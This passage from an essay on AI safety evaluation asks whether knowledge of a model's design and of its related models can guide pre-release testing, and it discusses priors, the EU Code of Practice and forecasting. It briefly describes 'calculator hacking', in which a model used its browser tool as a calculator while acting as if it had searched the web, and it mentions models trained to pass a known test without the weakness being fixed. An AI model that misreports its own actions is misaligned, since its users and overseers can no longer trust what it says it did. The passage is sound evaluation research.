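A matched comparison suggests that the training objective at least partly explains why errors are similar across model families. Architecture could also contribute, since most families use the same one. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model (a modern recurrent network). They trained each architecture six times from different random starts, with the same tokenizer and the same texts in the same order.

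At many points during training, researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. They compared those probabilities with three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence.

All the models went through three phases. At first, their predictions increasingly followed word frequency. For "She poured him a cup of", a model at this stage might favour "the" because it is common. In the second phase, predictions depended less on frequency and more on the preceding words, so the model would move towards "tea" or "coffee". In the third, the balance between frequency and context began to stabilise. Existing transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters showed the same phases, though at different times.

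From the 80th training step onwards, the word probabilities of the three architectures correlated at 0.93 or more. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may be the largest influence on these phases. This fits the argument of McCoy and colleagues, who predict from the training objective that nearly every model will make the same kinds of error.

A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14% of the variation unexplained (0.93² ≈ 0.86). The test was also unlikely to reveal the differences that theory predicts, because the words came from single sentences, which are far too short to fill the fixed-size memory of Mamba or RWKV. The Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 and 169 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens, so larger models might differ more later in training.

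### How common errors and distinctive failures can both exist

Most of the evidence from many models suggests that they perform and fail in similar ways. One number captures most of the variation in scores, accurate models choose the same wrong answers, and models from different families share almost as many errors as models from the same family. Yet matched comparisons have found weaknesses specific to particular designs, such as the recurrent model that predicted most text as well as a transformer but did worse on repeated phrases. Both findings can hold because a distinctive weakness may affect only a small share of the questions in a general test.

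Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions, and only 20 require copying a long list. B has a fixed-size memory and fails all 20, while A gets them all right.

| Kind of question | Number | Only A fails | Only B fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a long list | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Everything else | 980 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each model fails 200 questions, so both have an error rate of 20%, and a regression on overall scores would treat them as equal. They fail 10% of the questions together. Rearranging the formula for shared error gives the correlation:

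r = (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.375

This correlation is slightly higher than the average of 0.36 that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families using one of their probes. By that measure, A and B look about as similar as models from the same family, although B fails every copying question and A fails none. Those 20 questions hardly affect the correlation, which would be about 0.41 without them. B would also have scored higher than A without them, at 81.6% against 79.6%.

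## Could design information guide testing before a model is released?

A tester who knows a model's design can look for a weakness that a general test would rarely trigger. Suppose a model with a fixed-size memory fails 30% of long copying tasks, and such tasks make up 2% of a general test. Each randomly chosen question then has a 0.6% chance of producing a copying failure. A tester who asks 100 of these questions has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one copying failure, while a tester who gives the model ten long copying tasks has about a 97% chance.

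Developers can also use what they know about a model to skip tests, on the grounds that it resembles an older model that passed them. This relies on the same kind of prediction as using that knowledge to look for weaknesses, but a wrong prediction does much more harm. It leaves users to discover a weakness that the skipped test was meant to find, whereas a tester who looks for a weakness that isn't there only wastes ten questions.

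### Adding tests

To justify an extra test, a tester doesn't need to predict a failure rate. It is enough that the failure is more likely in this design than in others and that the test is cheap. The evidence so far suggests these priorities:

| Design choice | Tests it suggests first | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | Rare versions of common tasks; obscure facts, counting abstentions | Strong, but applies to nearly every model |
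| No reversed or gapped training text | Facts asked in the reverse order | Strong |
| Diffusion | Long replies at several step settings | Moderate; none on jailbreaks |
| Recurrent layers only | Copying pasted lists; continuing exact phrases | Strong |
| Hybrid of attention and recurrent layers | Closing brackets; exact look-up in long inputs | Weak; differences are small |
| Mixture of experts | Several kinds of jailbreak; unpublished maths problems | Weak; no matched safety comparison |
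| Tokenizer | Undertrained tokens; decorative Unicode; sums with and without commas | Strong for specific inputs, weak for average robustness |
| Distillation | Harmful requests; the teacher's known defects | Moderate; depends on lineage |
| Post-training | Unanswerable questions; jailbreaks under the product's own system prompts | Strong |

The last column rates how well the evidence links a design choice to a failure, not how common or harmful the failure is.

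The main objection is that testing time is limited, so each added test displaces another, and theory only points to weaknesses somebody has already thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "calculator hacking", a failure that appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Nothing in the research on attention or tokenizers would have led a tester to look for this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that an automated search through ordinary conversations would have caught it before release.

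Developers can also train a model to pass a well-known test without fixing the weakness behind it, as seems to have happened with counting the letters in "strawberry". Tests chosen based on a model's design therefore work best as a small addition to a broad set of tests, with new questions each time.

### Skipping tests

Skipping a test is easiest to justify when the test is expensive. In an uplift trial, for example, researchers recruit people to attempt a dangerous task or a safe stand-in for it, some with the model's help and some without. If a new model is weaker than one that has already gone through such a trial, another trial is unlikely to change anyone's decision, and experts could spend the time examining a more capable model.

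The argument against using design information to guide testing is that models that are similar in one respect may differ in another. Vicuna shares a pretrained model with Llama-2-7B-chat but is much easier to jailbreak. Anyone who had skipped jailbreak tests on Vicuna because of the shared pretrained model would have missed that difference.

Skipping tests also removes evidence that could have shown the prediction was wrong. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, but a tester who expects almost no failures runs 30 tests instead of 300. The chance of seeing no failures rises from 5% to 74%, and a clean result would seem to confirm the tester's expectation.

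### How prior knowledge changes an estimate

A Beta prior is a simple way to combine earlier knowledge with new results. It treats the earlier knowledge as if it were a set of imaginary tests, with *a* failures and *b* passes. After the real tests, the estimated failure rate is

(a + real failures) / (a + b + real tests)

A tester with no earlier knowledge can use a flat prior (a = b = 1), under which every failure rate is equally likely.

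Suppose a new model's siblings, meaning earlier models with a similar design, fail 5% of the time, and the tester counts this as 100 tests. Then a = 5 and b = 95. If the siblings fail only 0.1% of the time, the same weight gives a = 0.1 and b = 99.9. The table shows how each prior affects the estimate:

| Siblings' failure rate | New model's failures | Estimate using siblings | Estimate from a flat prior |
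|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 in 300 | 5/400 = 1.25% | 1/302 = 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 3 in 300 | 3.1/400 = 0.78% | 4/302 = 1.32% |

Suppose the developer will release the model only if the estimate is below 1%. The siblings' results reverse the decision in both rows. With the worrying siblings, the developer has to keep testing, and the estimate drops below 1% after about 100 more passes. If those siblings were misleading, the only harm is the unnecessary testing. With the reassuring siblings, the developer releases a model they would have held back under the flat prior. If those siblings were misleading, users get a model that fails more often than the limit allows.

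The tester can check a prior by calculating how likely it made the results. Under the 5% prior, 300 passes in a row had less than a 0.1% chance, so the new model is probably quite different from its siblings, and 1.25% is probably too high. Under the 0.1% prior, three or more failures had about a 4% chance, which is a much weaker warning that a busy tester could easily dismiss as bad luck. The check therefore gives less protection in the case where a mistake is more dangerous.

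### How much weight siblings deserve

In the example, 100 was an arbitrary choice. A better weight depends on how much the siblings differ from each other. If their average failure rate is m and the standard deviation between them is s, the matching Beta prior has a weight of

m(1 − m) / s² − 1

For an average of 5%, a weight of 100 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If three siblings fail 1%, 5% and 9% of the time, they have the same average, but the standard deviation is 4 points and the weight falls to about 29. With that lower weight, the estimate after 300 passes would be 0.4% instead of 1.25%. Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna failed 2% and 96% of the time under the same attack. The formula gives a negative weight for that pair, so siblings this different should be given no weight.

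The formula assumes that the new model differs from its siblings only as much as they differ from each other. If its developer has changed the refusal training, the siblings' jailbreak results should get much less weight than the formula gives them, though their results on misspelled words may still be useful if the tokenizer is the same. The weight should therefore vary by type of failure. Three siblings are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so a cautious tester would reduce the weight when the siblings' results are good.

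Data on OpenAI's models give a rough check on what weight is reasonable. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations, and the rates of 11 rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The prior of 5% with a weight of 100 implies only about a 36% chance of a change that large. These misbehaviours were much rarer than 5%, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a weight of 100 can be too high even for successive models from one developer.

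### What developers do in late 2026

Developers already skip some tests for some models, mainly because of measured capabilities rather than architecture. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess whether Claude Sonnet 5 could help with chemical and biological weapons. It omitted uplift trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, because Sonnet 5 "does not push the capability frontier". Anthropic's general reason, given in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, is that it considers high-effort tests unlikely to change the risk assessment for such models.

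This uses earlier results more carefully than assuming that a model is safe because related models were. Nobody could call Sonnet 5 less capable without first running the automated tests on it. But capability results are a poor guide to a model's behavior. For example, Opus 5 was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 and still hallucinated slightly more.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that test results carry over unevenly from one model to the next. On chemical and biological risks, Anthropic found Opus 5.5 only modestly different from Claude Mythos 5.1 and reached the same overall judgement, partly because Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that limited Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had to repeat its tests of long conversations to learn that Opus 5.5 handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, and surveillance and influence operations worse.

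Anthropic also uses its training methods and its experience with earlier models as evidence about risks that tests might miss. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) says experience with prior models suggests that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers. The report also argues that the training processes used for these models were somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make earlier models a poor guide. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also used experience with prior models as evidence.

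When one assessment relies on an earlier one, a change to the earlier one can affect the later one. In July, Anthropic judged the alignment risk from Opus 5 to be very low, partly because it had judged the same of Claude Fable 5 and saw no new concerning properties in Opus 5. By September, Anthropic described the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", citing an August report. A developer that reuses earlier findings therefore needs to record which assessments depend on which.

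Published accounts give little sign that government testers choose tests based on a model's architecture. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5's ability to attack simulated computer networks and contributed to the model's alignment assessment. Government testers may receive design details privately, but any effect on their choice of tests isn't public.

### What the EU Code of Practice allows

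The European Union's AI Act places binding obligations on developers of general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which is voluntary and dated 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code's signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's obligations on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

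The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces in full, applies only to the most advanced models. The Code's chairs assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter concerns "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. It mentions a tendency to hallucinate as a possible source of such risks but sets no standard for everyday factual errors.

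The chapter requires developers to give the AI Office a high-level description of a model's architecture, training method and data before release, including how these differ from those of their other models. They must also keep a detailed description of the architecture for at least ten years and provide it on request. If a new architecture greatly improves capability or efficiency, they must summarise its characteristics. The chapter has no similar rule for an architecture that introduces a new kind of failure, although developers must report other information relevant to a material change in risk.

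It also lets developers reuse evidence through the idea of a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares the new model with a safe reference model, which must have been on the market before the Code's publication or have completed the full risk assessment. The developer must know enough about the reference model, including relevant details of its architecture, and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

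- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

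If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to get independent outside experts to evaluate it before release, give such experts free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report. The developer must still run internal evaluations. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete whatever it skipped.

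The conditions don't require the two models to have the same architecture or training recipe. This is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, since a model that scores lower on good tests of that knowledge probably has less to offer an attacker. The comparison is less reliable for jailbreaks, because the third condition covers differences in safety measures only if they are known, and a developer that hasn't attacked both models in the same way may not know of any. The Code tells developers to allow a wide safety margin for missing information, but running the same jailbreak tests on both models would be a better safeguard.

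### What outsiders can learn about a model's design

Outside testers often lack the information needed to use the table of tests. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. The system card for Sonnet 5 describes the broad sources of the model's training data and says that post-training aimed to match the values in Anthropic's published constitution, but the card's training section doesn't give the model's architecture or size.

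That training section also mentions synthetic data generated by other models but doesn't name them, so a tester can't tell whether Sonnet 5 might have inherited a known defect from one of them. Under the Code, the AI Office can ask for a detailed description of the architecture, but the summaries developers publish only have to cover the results of the risk assessment and the safety measures.

Outsiders can still gather indirect evidence about a model's design, for example by looking for glitch tokens in a related open model or by pasting in a long list to see whether the model can copy it. But once they run tests to work out the design, they are measuring failures directly, and knowing the design adds less. Design information is most useful to developers and regulators, who can have it before anyone runs a test.

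### Forecasting failures with and without the model

Some researchers try to predict test results before anyone runs the test. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), a language model receives the name of the model under test and a description of the task and set-up. It predicts a score from 0 to 100 and gives a confidence level. In one version, it can search for related papers first. Such forecasts could help testers decide which tests to run first, though each predicts only an average score.

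Other methods run the model on a limited number of inputs and extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a given bad behaviour. A query with a 1% probability will usually look safe in a single test. The highest probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually effective query. Jones and colleagues found that this rise is regular enough to extrapolate to as many as 1,000 times more queries than they tested. A developer might therefore use 10,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10 million.

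Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave by giving it users' conversations with its predecessor. The new model wrote the next reply in each conversation, and a grading model counted the bad replies. After the new model's release, the researchers graded real traffic the same way and compared the two rates. They did this for several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations in total.

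For GPT-5.4, they preregistered their hypotheses and fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, although the predictions included a change to the method made after the model's release. They compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate was more stable.

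A previous model's results are therefore a strong starting point, but they are least useful when the new model differs from the previous one, which is when a test matters most. The simulation also made one very large error, predicting calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real service, such as how the model's tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

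Outsiders can use a weaker version of this method. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Neither version can find very rare failures directly, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several methods for such cases, including some that use a model's internal activations to guide the search.

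### A study that could settle the question

None of these forecasts isolates the value of knowing a model's design. A study could do so by asking forecasters to predict failure rates for unreleased models. One group would know only each model's size, date and developer. A second group would also know its architecture, tokenizer, training data, lineage and post-training. A third would know the same facts as the first, plus the results of earlier models from the same developer, because the work on GPT-5.4 shows that predictions based on those results are hard to beat.

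Each group would register its predictions before testing began. Testers who hadn't seen the predictions would then run every test on every model, with the same attacks, number of attempts and judge. They would report false answers separately from abstentions. They would also report jailbreak rates for several system prompts, since the rate can change with the prompt.

The score should reward accurate probabilities. Suppose a model fails 6 of 300 tests, the basic group predicted a failure rate of 5%, and the design group predicted 2%. The difference in log-likelihood is

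6 × log(0.02/0.05) + 294 × log(0.98/0.95) = −5.5 + 9.1 = 3.6

The design group therefore gave the actual result about 38 times the probability the basic group did (e^3.64 ≈ 38). Adding up these differences across many models would show whether design information helps in general or only for a few kinds of failure. The study would need to include models from many developers and treat closely related models, such as versions of Qwen, as a group because they aren't independent tests of a theory.

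The practical problem is getting the information, since some companies don't publish even a model's size. They would have to give the organisers the design details in confidence, including those of models they later decide not to release. Otherwise the study would have to use open models. The organisers could build on the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) cites the competition's baselines.

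The same data could test both uses of design information. To evaluate adding tests, the researchers would let each group choose the same number of tests and compare how many failures the groups found. To evaluate skipping tests, they would ask each group which tests it considered unnecessary, then count how many of those revealed a failure rate above an agreed limit. Evaluating skipping would need a large study, because even if a group named 60 tests and none revealed a problem, it could still be wrong about 5% of the time. At that error rate, the chance of 60 correct choices is 0.95^60, or roughly 5%.
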